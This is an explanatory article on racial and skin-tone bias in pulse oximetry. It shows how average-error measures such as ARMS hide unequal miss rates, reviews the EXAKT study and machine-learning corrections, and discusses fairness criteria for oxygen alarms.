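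In real devices, most of ARMS comes from the spread of the errors. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three oximeters on 100 patients. The best, made by Nihon Kohden, had an ARMS of 2.91%, just inside the 3% limit that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013. Its bias was 0.61 points, and 95% of its errors were expected to fall between −5.0 and +6.2 points. That range implies a spread of about 2.9 points, so the bias contributed roughly 4% of the squared ARMS. For the other two devices, the same calculation gives 12% and 16%. A change in bias can therefore be large enough to affect patients but hardly alter ARMS.

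### Equal ARMS, unequal misses

Suppose two groups of patients have a true SaO2 of 90%, and an alarm goes off when SpO2 is 92% or less. The device's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups, but its bias is −1 point in group A and +1 point in group B. Its readings therefore average 89% in group A and 91% in group B. ARMS is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, in both groups.

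A patient in group A is missed only if the reading is more than 3 points, or 1.5 times the spread, above the group's average. That happens about 7% of the time. In group B, a reading more than 1 point above that group's average is enough, and the miss rate is about 31%.

False alarms, by contrast, would be more common in group A. For patients with an SaO2 of 95%, the alarm would go off about 16% of the time in group A and 2% in group B.

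A lower ARMS can even accompany a higher miss rate. If the spread in group A were 2.5 instead of 2, its ARMS would rise to 2.69, but the device would still miss only about 12% of these patients. If two devices had these figures, a hospital choosing by ARMS alone would pick the one with more than twice as many misses.

The two measures also rank the skin tones differently in the studies that Singh pooled. ARMS was 3.96% for light skin, 4.71% for medium and 4.15% for dark, while bias was 0.70, 0.27 and 1.27 points respectively. Medium skin had the highest ARMS but the smallest bias. Light and dark skin had nearly the same ARMS, although bias was significantly higher for dark skin.

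### Five home oximeters tested in intensive care

The EXAKT study by Martin and colleagues shows how much this matters with real patients. It tested five NHS home oximeters on 903 ventilated patients in 24 intensive care units in England between June 2022 and August 2024. BMJ Group explains that the study took place in intensive care because patients there have lower oxygen levels and staff routinely test their arterial blood.

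Just before taking a routine blood sample, staff put two of the five models on fingers of the same hand and noted the readings. They repeated this over 24 hours. The 5,656 samples yielded 11,018 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 values. Clinicians used a separate hospital oximeter to guide treatment, so the study readings didn't affect care.

Staff could measure skin tone only after a patient had joined the study, using a spectrophotometer on the back of the hand. The study's protocol, *UK-ROX Protocol Addendum* (2022), therefore planned to recruit by ethnicity, with about one third White patients and two thirds from all other groups. In the end, 150 patients had dark skin and 111 had light or very light skin. Martin and colleagues used statistical models to compare a patient with a skin-tone angle (ITA) of −44°, the median of the dark group, with one at 46°, the median of the light group. When comparing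 readings, they held SaO2, hemoglobin and the oximeter model constant.

At the same SaO2, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for the patient with dark skin, depending on the device. ARMS showed no clear or consistent pattern across skin tones.

Miss rates were higher for dark skin than for light skin on all five devices. Martin and colleagues defined hypoxemia as an SaO2 of 92% or less and counted a miss when the device read above 94%. According to the NHS diary for patients, readings at that level meant that all was well. Across the devices, the miss rate was 1.2–26.9% for light skin and 7.6–62.2% for dark skin. The gap on each device ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points, and misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common for dark skin. Lowering the threshold from 94% to 92% gave the same pattern. False alarms were less common for dark skin at both thresholds.

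A shift of 1.5 points can have a large effect because most patients with hypoxemia are close to the cut-off. Of the 891 samples with an SaO2 of 92% or less, 796 were between 88% and 92%. Suppose a patient has an SaO2 of 92%, the alarm goes off when the oximeter reads 94% or less, and the spread of its readings is 2 points. Raising the bias from 0 to 1.5 points increases the chance of a miss from 16% to 40%.

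The choice of device mattered at least as much as skin tone. The lowest miss rate for dark skin, 7.6%, was well below the highest for light skin, 26.9%. Devices that tended to read low missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms than devices that tended to read high.

EXAKT suggests that subtracting a point or so from the readings of people with dark skin would help but might not be enough. The study also reported the AUC, which here is the probability that a patient with hypoxemia gets a lower reading than a patient without it. The AUC tended to fall as skin got darker, so the readings seem to separate patients with and without hypoxemia less well in dark skin, whatever the threshold. Subtracting a constant from every reading in a group would not change this, because it leaves that group's AUC the same.

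### Where a device switches from too high to too low

Each of the five devices reads too high below a certain saturation and too low above it. Martin and colleagues call this saturation the tipping point, and it differs between devices.

Darker skin raises the readings on both sides of that point. At normal oxygen levels, which are above it, the device reads too low, so the increase brings the reading closer to the truth. At low oxygen levels, which are below it, the device already reads too high, so the increase makes the error worse.

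An average over all saturations combines the improvement with the harm. An invented example shows how completely this can hide the harm. A device has a spread of 2 points and an alarm at 92% or less. In each group, 84% of the samples have an SaO2 of 97% and 16% have one of 90%. (In EXAKT, too, 16% of samples were at 92% or less.) Dark skin raises every reading by 1 point.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
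|---|---|---|
| Bias at an SaO2 of 97% | −1 | 0 |
| Bias at an SaO2 of 90% | +1 | +2 |
| Bias over all samples | −0.68 | +0.32 |
| ARMS over all samples | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| Accuracy of the alarm | 93% | 91% |
| Miss rate | 31% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The device works slightly better for people with dark skin when judged by bias or ARMS over all samples, but it misses half of their low-oxygen cases and less than a third of those in people with light skin. The alarm's accuracy differs by less than two percentage points between the groups. ARMS calculated only from the samples at 90% would be 2.24 for light skin and 2.83 for dark skin, which would reveal the problem.

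Samples from patients with plenty of oxygen usually dominate such averages. In EXAKT, 68% of the samples had an SaO2 above 94%. Martin and colleagues conclude that ARMS is not sensitive enough to reveal clinically important differences, and they criticize the 2017 international standard for relying on it alone. The standard that replaces it, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), also requires manufacturers to determine how bias differs with skin pigmentation.

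### How far the results apply

EXAKT tested home devices on critically ill patients, who often have poor blood flow to the fingers. Earlier research has found that poor blood flow increases the effect of skin tone, so the differences could be smaller among home users. Miss rates also depend on how far below the cut-off patients' saturations lie, which may also differ at home.

Only 95 of the 5,656 samples had an SaO2 below 88% after rounding. In patients with saturations this low, the devices tended to miss the problem, by reading above 92%, more often when the patient had darker skin, but the estimates were imprecise.

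Skin on the back of the hand may differ slightly in color from skin on the fingertip, where the oximeter sits. The results are limited to five inexpensive models. The protocol included recording the hospital oximeter's readings, but the published study didn't assess their accuracy, so it can't show whether hospital devices have the same problem.

Earlier studies of patients had conflicting results. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 394 intensive-care patients, in which bias was greater for darker skin, and a study of 400 hospital patients, in which skin tone made no difference to accuracy. Both studies assessed skin tone subjectively, which might explain some of the disagreement.

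Laboratory tests on healthy volunteers have also had mixed results. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, lowered the blood oxygen of 34 volunteers in steps and found that nine of the 11 devices performed worse in the darkest skin category than in the lightest. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters in a similar way and found that only 11 had a more positive bias in people with dark skin.

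The second result is the best evidence against assuming that every oximeter has this fault. It doesn't contradict EXAKT, because the devices and the people differed. Some groups of volunteers were also as small as 24, with perhaps a quarter of them dark-skinned, so a shift of a point or less would have been hard to measure reliably. In a statement from the University of Plymouth, Martin calls the EXAKT results complicated and says that every pulse oximeter is different. A hospital or health service therefore needs figures for the model it intends to buy, including miss rates by skin tone.

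### When a model corrects the reading

Some researchers hope to correct the readings with machine learning instead of new hardware. In *Addressing Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry*, Karli and Unluturk (2024) trained models to predict SaO2 from SpO2, the patient's race, weight, height, age and sex, and the time between the two measurements. They used BOLD, the Blood-gas and Oximetry Linked Dataset, which contains 49,099 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 measurements from intensive-care patients, taken at most five minutes apart.

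The study used only Black and White patients with an SaO2 between 85% and 99%, and balanced the sample so that equal numbers fell at 85–90% and above 90%. The best of the seven kinds of model was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees. It cut the mean squared error from 30.76 to 4.72, so ARMS, its square root, fell from 5.5 points to 2.2.

A model can have a lower average error without missing fewer cases of low oxygen. A model trained to minimize the mean squared error does best by predicting the average SaO2 of patients with similar inputs. When readings are noisy, that average lies between the reading and the value most patients have. An unusually low reading is often partly a chance error, so the model estimates a value closer to normal. This reduces the error for most patients but raises the estimate for those whose oxygen really is low.

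Suppose patients' true saturations average 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the device has no bias and errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is then halfway between the reading and 96%. This correction halves the mean squared error, from 4 to 2. But if a patient's true SaO2 is 90% and the alarm sounds at 92% or below, the raw reading misses the patient 16% of the time. The corrected reading falls to 92% only if the raw reading falls to 88%, so it misses the patient 84% of the time, about five times as often.

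This particular harm is easy to undo by setting the alarm at a corrected value of 94%. That corresponds to a raw 92%, so the alarm would go off for the same patients as before. The danger comes from using corrected values with rules written for uncorrected ones, such as those in the NHS diary or NEWS2. A correction like this can halve the average error without adding any information about who has hypoxemia.

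The BOLD figures show that a lower mean squared error can require little skill. Karli and Unluturk also report R², which compares a set of predictions with a constant guess at the average SaO2. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant guess, and a negative value is worse. The uncorrected oximeter readings had an R² of −0.33, so guessing the average for every patient would have had a mean squared error of about 23.1, well below the readings' 30.76. But because that guess is the same for every patient, it would set off the alarm for all of them or none.

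The oximeters look so poor here partly because the researchers selected data in which half of the patients had an SaO2 of 90% or less, where oximeters tend to read too high. Among ordinary patients, most of whom have normal saturations, the average error would be smaller, and a model trained on their readings would tend more strongly to pull low values up.

Karli and Unluturk reported the average error and also counted missed cases of hypoxemia in a test set of 1,440 patients. They defined hypoxemia as an SaO2 of 85–90% and set the alarm to trigger at any value below 93%.

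| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, original reading | 219 of 363 (60%) | 159 of 360 (44%) |
| Missed, corrected reading | 0 of 363 (0%) | 49 of 360 (14%) |
| False alarms, original reading | 24 of 360 (7%) | 26 of 357 (7%) |
| False alarms, corrected reading | 7 of 360 (2%) | 32 of 357 (9%) |

(The paper describes the missed cases as 26% of patients who needed treatment before the correction and 3.4% after it. Those percentages divide by all the patients in the test set. Among the 723 who needed treatment, the shares were 52% and 7%.)

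In this test, mean squared error fell from 30.76 to 4.72 after the correction, but that drop alone does not show how missed cases and false alarms changed in each group. The alarm missed far fewer patients in both groups. Before the correction it missed more Black patients, but afterwards every patient it missed was White. White patients also had slightly more false alarms than before.

But the result for Black patients looks too good. A model that works from a noisy reading should miss at least a few of 363 cases. This one missed none, which may be because of how the researchers balanced the data. A companion paper, *Quantifying Racial Bias in SpO2 Measurements Using a Machine Learning Approach* (Karli, Hilborn and Unluturk, 2025), used the same dataset, which after cleaning included 36,212 White patients and only 4,556 Black patients. If the test set was a fifth of the balanced data, a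 common choice, the full set contained about 1,800 records of Black patients with an SaO2 of 85–90%. That would be 40% of all the Black patients in the companion paper, which is hard to believe when only 16% of the samples in EXAKT were at 92% or less.

The correction paper doesn't give the size of the split or the method of balancing. One plausible explanation is that the researchers copied records from the smaller group, or generated similar artificial ones, before they set the test patients aside. Near-identical records would then have been in both the training and test data, and a model could have matched patients by weight, height and age instead of correcting the reading. The scores of the other models fit this explanation. A nearest-neighbors model, which looks up the most similar patients in the training data, had a mean squared error of 6.5, compared with 16.4 for linear regression.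 But a complicated relationship between the inputs and SaO2 could also produce this difference.

A test on patients from other hospitals, with their natural mix of saturations, would show how much of the improvement is real. It should report misses and false alarms for each group as well as the average error, and measure skin tone instead of relying on race.

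## Accuracy measured against a biased reading

Karli and Unluturk could count missed cases because every oximeter reading in their data came with an arterial blood sample. Developers of watches, cameras and other new devices rarely have such samples. They usually train and test against a finger oximeter and treat its reading as correct. *Performance evaluation of a ring-worn pulse oximeter*, for instance, compared a ring with a finger probe in a sleep laboratory. This kind of test measures how well the new device agrees with the oximeter. If the oximeter reads too high in people with dark skin, a device that agrees with it perfectly will also read too high, and the test will find no error.

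### When the answer key is wrong

In machine learning, the answer that a model learns to give is called the label. When the label is an oximeter reading, the model's true error has two parts:

estimate − SaO2 = (estimate − label) + (label − SaO2)

Testing an AI model's estimates against oximeter readings measures only how far the estimates differ from those readings. The test leaves out the oximeter's own error, which is the difference between its reading and arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) and can vary with skin tone.

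Suppose a finger oximeter reads 0.5 points too high on average in light skin and 2 points too high in dark skin. (The higher figure is plausible, since *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a meta-analysis, put the average error at 1.52 points in patients described as Black or African American.) The oximeter's readings have a spread of 2 points in both groups. A watch reproduces these readings exactly and sounds an alarm at 92% or less. The table shows what happens when everyone has a true SaO2 of 90%.

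| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average oximeter reading (the label) | 90.5% | 92% |
| Average watch reading | 90.5% | 92% |
| Watch's average error against the label | 0 | 0 |
| Watch's average error against SaO2 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Miss rate, judged by the label | 0% | 0% |
| Miss rate, judged by SaO2 | 23% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 77% | 50% |

The watch makes no errors when judged by the label. A patient whose oximeter reads 93% is labelled as having enough oxygen, so the lack of an alert counts as correct. The watch therefore passes accuracy parity and has equal miss rates, although it misses half of the patients with dark skin. Only the selection rates differ between the groups, because they don't depend on the label. But an auditor who trusted the oximeter would attribute that difference to the patients' oxygen levels, since by its readings 77% of the light-skinned patients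 have low oxygen and only 50% of the dark-skinned ones do.

A model can learn a different offset for each group only if its inputs contain some information about the group. A watch's light signal does, because it is weaker in darker skin. Suppose another estimator has no such information, and 80% of the people in its training data have light skin. The best it can do is learn the average offset, which is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 points. It then reads 0.8 points too high in both groups and, with the same spread, misses 27% of patients in each.

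A test against the oximeter would rank the two devices in the wrong order. The watch would show no error in either group. The other estimator would seem to read 0.3 points too high in light skin and 1.2 points too low in dark skin, and an auditor might call it biased. Training it to close that gap would make it reproduce the oximeter's error.

### Estimating oxygen from radio waves

*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates a sleeper's blood oxygen without touching or filming the person. A device in the bedroom sends out weak radio waves and picks up their reflections, which reveal the movements of breathing. A neural network uses these movements to estimate blood oxygen for every second of the night.

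Recordings that pair radio signals with oxygen levels are scarce, so the researchers trained the network on three large sleep studies in which people had worn a breathing belt and a pulse oximeter. Together the studies covered 5,765 people and about 48,000 hours. For people held out from training, the network's estimates differed from the oximeter readings by 1.58 points on average. For radio recordings of 32 other people, the average difference was 1.32 points. The researchers call the oximeter readings the ground truth.

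It also acknowledges that oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin, and argues that breathing and radio signals have no such bias. To support this, He and colleagues plotted the oximeter readings and the model's estimates for Black and white subjects. The oximeter readings were higher on average among Black subjects, while the model's estimates differed less between the two groups. The researchers concluded that the model corrects or reduces the oximeter's bias.

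They may be right, but the plot can't show it without arterial samples. Comparing the distribution of estimates between groups is much like comparing selection rates, because both leave out what was true of each person. Perhaps the Black subjects really had higher saturations, and the model hid a real difference. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* reported a similar pattern in another set of sleep-laboratory patients. Average oximeter saturation was 95.3% for Black patients and 93.8% for White patients, and the gap was 1.6 points after statistical adjustment. That is close to the 1.52-point error in the meta-analysis, which makes oximeter bias a plausible explanation, but oximeter readings alone can't show how much of the gap is real.

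The estimates could also be alike because the model pulls them all toward the average, as models trained to minimize average error tend to do. He and colleagues point out that their model made larger errors when the oximeter reading was very low, because the training data contained little time at such levels. These low readings matter most for detecting hypoxemia.

Even if the model removed the difference between the groups, it could still read too high in both, like the estimator that was off by 0.8 points. Its design could also bring the difference back. The network has separate output branches for different categories of people, and the researchers used sex and sleep stage to choose between them. The paper mentions race as another variable easily available when the model is in use. With a branch for each race, the model could have learned each group's oximeter error from the labels.

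### When the biased reading is an input

An oximeter's error can also affect a model whose label has nothing to do with oximetry. *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training pairs of models that differed in only one input. One model in each pair received SaO2 from a blood sample, and the other received SpO2 from an oximeter. Both also received the patient's age, sex, other vital signs, laboratory results and scores for organ failure.

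The researchers used an extended version of BOLD, with 163,396 pairs of measurements from 34,252 intensive-care patients in the United States. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, and 24% of the pairs came from patients who did. Other versions predicted breathing failure and worsening organ failure over the next 24 hours.

The main result concerns patients whose SpO2 was at least 3 points above their SaO2. The model using SaO2 predicted 63% of the deaths in this group and the model using SpO2 predicted 59%, so the miss rate rose from 37% to 41%. The paper calls the share of deaths predicted "recall", which is another name for sensitivity.

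Accuracy, however, was higher for the model with SpO2. A reading that is too high makes a patient look healthier, so the model predicts fewer deaths. It then misses more deaths but raises fewer false alarms, which can raise accuracy because most patients survive. If 240 of 1,000 such patients died, a four-point fall in recall would mean about ten more missed deaths, so removing more than ten false alarms would raise accuracy. When SpO2 was too low, the model with SpO2 caught more deaths but was less accurate.

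The AUC often hardly changed, but this offers limited reassurance because the researchers calculated it within groups of patients whose readings were wrong by similar amounts. Shifting every reading in a group by about the same amount hardly changes that group's AUC, even if it moves more patients below the alarm threshold.

The experiment is good evidence that an oximeter's error can carry through to a model's predictions, but much weaker evidence of racial harm. Martins and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models for Black patients, even though more of them had occult hypoxemia (3.8%, compared with 2.8% of White patients), defined here as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 88% or more. For Asian patients, the model using SpO2 did worse than the other model on a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, but there were only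 605 of these patients.

A racial difference would have been hard to detect in any case. Suppose the share of patients with SpO2 at least 3 points too high were ten percentage points larger among Black patients than White patients. If such readings lowered recall by four points and other readings had no effect, recall for the two groups would differ by 0.4 points. A small average effect can still matter to the patients whose readings are wrong. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers repeated the comparison on ten overlapping sets of training data, which tends to make P values too small. Some of the gaps between SpO2 and SaO2 will also reflect changes in blood oxygen during the minutes between the two measurements rather than faulty readings.

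The critical-care newsletter ICCN (2026) cites this experiment in arguing that fairness audits check the algorithm but not the sensor that supplies its data. It adds that equal performance across races proves little if the same oximeter produced both the input and the label. This objection is sound for a model that uses past SpO2 to predict whether SpO2 will soon fall below 90%, because if the oximeter always reads too high, the model will correctly predict wrong readings. The objection is weaker when the label is death, which a hospital records without an oximeter. An audit of the mortality model can find the additional missed deaths if it measures miss rates as well as accuracy.

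### Breathing events that don't count

In sleep medicine, the oximeter helps determine the diagnosis itself. People with obstructive sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during sleep because their airway closes or narrows. Clinicians calculate how many pauses (apneas) and shallow episodes (hypopneas) occur per hour of sleep. A total of five or more per hour usually counts as sleep apnea.

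Whether a shallow episode counts depends partly on oxygen saturation. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* describes two rules in common use. Both require airflow to fall by at least 30%. The 4% rule also requires oxygen saturation to drop by at least four percentage points. The 3% rule requires either a drop of at least three points or a brief arousal from sleep, visible in the patient's brain waves. Medicare, Medicaid and many commercial insurers in the United States use only the 4% rule.

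Azarbarzin and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham examined how the 4% criterion works for Black and White people. Their study appeared in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*, and Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) summarizes it. They used data from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study, two of the three sleep studies that supplied the labels for the radio-based model. The researchers identified breathing events from airflow and counted how many came with a four-point drop in oxygen. They also compared oxygen-based severity with a measure based on the heart rate's response to each event.

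The share of events that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in MESA, and 20% lower in the Sleep Heart Health Study. The heart-rate measure showed no comparable difference.

A gap of this size could change a diagnosis. Suppose two people each have 12 shallow episodes an hour and no complete pauses. If half of the first person's episodes meet the criterion, the count is 6 an hour, which is enough for a diagnosis. If the second person's share is 20% lower, at 40%, the count is 4.8, just below the cut-off.

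The error has to grow as oxygen falls to explain the result, because a constant offset cancels out of a drop in oxygen, just as it does when patients compare a reading with their baseline. If an oximeter reads 0.5 points too high at 96% and 1.5 points too high at 92%, it shows the four-point fall as only three points, from 96.5% to 93.5%, so the episode doesn't count. Oximeter errors do tend to grow as oxygen falls, and more so in darker skin.

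Oxygen may also really have fallen less during these events in Black participants, and only arterial samples taken at the time could rule that out. The heart-rate result makes this less likely, but heart rate depends on more than oxygen. The researchers also found that the heart-rate measure was significantly associated with cardiovascular events or death in Black participants in both studies, while the oxygen-based measures were not. This suggests the oxygen readings were missing something important, but a significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for another don't by themselves show that the first predicts better.

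Other comparisons have found no racial difference. MDedge reported an earlier analysis of 1,955 MESA participants by Azarbarzin's group, in which Black and White participants both had about 19 events an hour on an index that uses the 3% cut-off. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* found that the choice between the 3% and 4% rules affected diagnosis differently by sex but not by race. These findings don't necessarily contradict the new study. Both rules use the same oximeter, so comparing them may not reveal an error that affects both. A yes-or-no diagnosis also changes only for people near the diagnostic cut-off, so many patients could lose a fifth of their counted events and still be diagnosed with sleep apnea.

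### Auditing with few blood samples

An audit needs a reference that doesn't share the error being checked for. For a device that estimates oxygen saturation, that reference is SaO2 measured by a co-oximeter in blood drawn at nearly the same moment as the device's reading. For a model that predicts deterioration, it is an outcome that staff can establish without the oximeter.

Arterial samples are scarce outside intensive care because taking one requires puncturing an artery, which clinicians rarely do without a medical reason. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found paired measurements in the records of general wards run by the US Veterans Health Administration. But such samples come from patients whom clinicians had decided to test, and clinicians are less likely to test a patient whose oximeter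 reading is reassuring.

Drawing blood mainly from patients with low oximeter readings can hide most of the missed cases. Suppose a ward has 100 patients with hypoxemia in each of two groups, and the oximeter misses 20 in group A and 40 in group B. Staff draw blood from 90% of the patients with low readings but only 20% of those with reassuring ones. In group A, the records then contain 72 detected cases and 4 missed ones, a miss rate of 5% when the true rate is 20%. In group B, they contain 54 detected cases and 8 missed ones, a miss rate of 13% when the true rate is 40%.

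Hospitals could correct for this by drawing blood from a random sample of patients at each level of SpO2, including the reassuring levels. If they tested 20% of the patients with reassuring readings, each missed case would stand for five. The 8 missed cases in group B would become 40, and the 54 detected cases, each standing for 1/0.9 patients, would become 60. That gives the true miss rate of 40%, although an estimate based on eight patients would be imprecise. Hospitals would have to choose the patients at random, because the sickest-looking patients with reassuring readings may not resemble the rest.

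Developers who can't take blood samples can estimate a watch's average error using studies that did. If the watch reads on average 0.2 points below a finger oximeter in dark skin, and that oximeter reads 2 points too high, the watch reads 1.8 points too high. This works only if the oximeter's error was measured on the same model, in similar people and at similar saturations. The miss rate can't be calculated from these averages, because it depends on whether the watch and the oximeter tend to be wrong at the same moments.

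Comparing an oximeter with a device that doesn't use light could also expose a problem. The estimator without information about skin tone read 0.3 points above the oximeter in light skin and 1.2 points below it in dark skin. This 1.5-point gap equals the difference between the oximeter's two offsets. He and colleagues had the readings to make this comparison for Black and white subjects. A gap would not have proved that the oximeter was at fault, because a model that pulls high values toward the average could also produce one. Arterial samples from some of the people with the largest disagreements between the two devices would help show which one was wrong.

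## Equal rates of missed cases and false alarms

An auditor who has arterial samples can compare miss rates and false alarm rates between groups, and Hardt and colleagues defined two fairness criteria in these terms. Equal opportunity requires the same miss rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the same miss rate and also the same false alarm rate. For groups A and B, equalized odds means that

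P(alarm | hypoxemia, A) = P(alarm | hypoxemia, B)

P(alarm | no hypoxemia, A) = P(alarm | no hypoxemia, B)

where P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". Equal opportunity requires only the first line. Under equalized odds, once someone knows whether a patient has hypoxemia, learning the patient's group doesn't help to predict the alarm.

Hardt and colleagues had in mind decisions such as lending, where equal opportunity gives everyone who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one. With a monitor, the alarm corresponds to the loan and should sound for people with hypoxemia. Groups with different base rates can satisfy both criteria, because each rate is calculated only among people with the condition or only among people without it.

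### Why a monitor should meet them

The argument for using these criteria has three premises, and the first is that the reference is trustworthy. In many applications it isn't. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that US police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, so a model trained to predict arrests can overstate the risk that Black people will reoffend. In blood-oxygen monitoring, the reference is SaO2, a physical quantity that a co-oximeter measures directly in blood rather than through the skin. The cut-off for hypoxemia is a convention, but it is the same for everyone.

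The second premise is that missing hypoxemia does more harm than a false alarm. This doesn't hold for every clinical tool. For instance, Roy and colleagues point out that a false positive from a score that predicts death in hospital can lead to a premature conversation about end-of-life care. The more harm false alarms do, the stronger the case for equalized odds over equal opportunity alone.

The third premise is moral: people who are equally ill should have an equal chance of detection. Even if it is nobody's fault that darker skin makes the measurement harder, manufacturers should address the problem because they can improve their sensors, while patients can't change their skin. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about incentives. Their criteria shift the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data.

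Together, the premises support equal miss rates, and equal false alarm rates where false alarms are harmful. But the third premise is about people who are equally ill, while a miss rate averages over everyone with hypoxemia, whether mild or severe.

### Error rates in US intensive care

Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli calculated both error rates in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), using intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals in the eICU research database. They paired each SaO2 value with the SpO2 reading closest in time, if one was taken within ten minutes. About 81% of the 218,000 pairs came from white patients.

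The oximeters read 2.60 points too high on average for Black patients and 1.58 points too high for white patients. The errors also varied more among Black patients, exceeding 10 points in 8.1% of their pairs, compared with 4.9% for white patients.

Patwari and colleagues then treated the oximeter as an alarm that goes off at an SpO2 of 88% or less. They defined hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88%. The alarm missed 78% of cases in Black patients and 70% in white patients, and its false alarm rate was also higher for Black patients, at 2.8% compared with 2.5%.

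The simpler tests would hardly have noticed. Suppose that each group has 20,000 pairs and that 5% of them show hypoxemia.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with hypoxemia | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 220 | 300 |
| Missed | 780 | 700 |
| False alarms | 532 | 475 |
| Selection rate | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy | 93.4% | 94.1% |

Among Black patients the alarm detects 80 fewer cases but gives 57 more false alarms, so the total number of alarms differs by only 23, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.97. With these error rates, the ratio would fall below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 only if more than about 29% of the pairs in each group showed hypoxemia. Accuracy differs by less than a percentage point, and is a poor guide here anyway, because an alarm that never went off would be 95% accurate.

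The miss rates are high in both groups partly because the alarm level leaves no margin for a device that reads too high. Some errors may also reflect real changes in a patient's oxygen between the reading and the blood sample, although Patwari and colleagues found no significant difference in their results when they changed the maximum time between the two to five or twenty minutes.

### Shifted readings and noisy readings

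Whether a selection-rate test reveals a faulty oximeter depends on the kind of fault. If the device reads too high by a constant amount, fewer readings fall below the alarm level, so the alarm misses more cases and gives fewer false alarms. Both changes lower the selection rate. Extra noise lifts some low readings above the alarm level, which adds missed cases, and pushes some normal readings below it, which adds false alarms. The effects of these two changes on the selection rate at least partly cancel.

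In this invented example, 10% of patients have an SaO2 of 90% and the rest have an SaO2 of 96%. The alarm goes off when the device reads 92% or less. The first device has no bias and a spread of 2 points.

| | No bias, spread 2 | Reads 1 point high | Spread of 3 | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 16% | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| False alarm rate | 2.3% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Selection rate | 10.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 10.6% |
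| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

The shift alone lowers the selection rate by more than a quarter, enough to fail the four-fifths rule, but leaves accuracy unchanged. Noise alone raises the selection rate here, because most patients have normal oxygen, and for them noise can only cause false alarms. With both faults, the two effects cancel, so the selection rate looks normal even though the miss rate has more than doubled.

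Patwari and colleagues found more misses and more false alarms among Black patients, a pattern that resembles the last column. The EXAKT results resemble the second column, since Martin and colleagues found more misses but fewer false alarms in darker skin. Comparing selection rates would have been more likely to expose the problem in the EXAKT devices.

### Why a separate threshold falls short

An obvious and old remedy is to set a different alarm level for each group. According to Al-Halawani and colleagues, an early study by Jubran and Tobin found that an SpO2 target of 92% reliably indicated satisfactory oxygenation in white patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95%.

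Patwari and colleagues tried this on their data by raising the alarm level for Black patients from 88% to 90%. Detection rose from 22% to 29.4%, close to the 30% rate for white patients. But the false alarm rate rose from 2.8% to 4.0%, well above the 2.5% rate for white patients.

A ROC curve plots the share of cases detected against the false alarm rate for every possible alarm level. Changing the alarm level only moves the device along this curve. If the readings in one group are shifted but otherwise the same, both groups have the same curve, which Hardt and colleagues call matching curves, and a different alarm level for one group can make both error rates equal. In the invented example, an alarm level of 93% would undo the one-point shift. Extra noise puts a group on a lower curve, and then no alarm level gives it both the detection rate and the false alarm rate of the other group.

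Patwari and colleagues found nearly matching curves for Asian and white patients. Raising the alarm level by one point for Asian patients made both error rates roughly equal between the groups, though there were about twenty times less data on Asian patients. In children, too, the fault may be closer to a shift in the readings. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports a bias of 4.3 points for Black patients and 3.5 for white patients, but the same spread of 5.0 points in both groups, based on 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 patients.

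Patwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that no hypoxemia detector can perform identically for Black and white patients. They tested alarms that use a single SpO2 reading, and a more accurate sensor or additional measurements could do better. Hardt and colleagues show that, even with the same readings, an operator can always equalize the rates of missed cases and false alarms by randomizing some decisions, although this makes the better-served group worse off.

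The higher alarm level nearly achieves equal opportunity. In the 20,000 pairs from Black patients, it would detect 74 more cases and produce 228 more false alarms, or about three for each additional case. Many clinicians would accept that if a false alarm means only a repeat reading. But the selection rate would rise to 5.3% for Black patients, compared with 3.9% for white patients, and the ratio of 0.74 fails the four-fifths rule.

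### Other objections to correcting by race

Skin tone varies widely within racial groups. Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, used skin-tone scores for 579 surgical patients. Research staff had scored the patients from 0 (no pigment) to 10 (darkest) by comparing their skin with pictures of hands. Patients who identified as Black scored from 1 to 9, and those who identified as white scored from 1 to 6.

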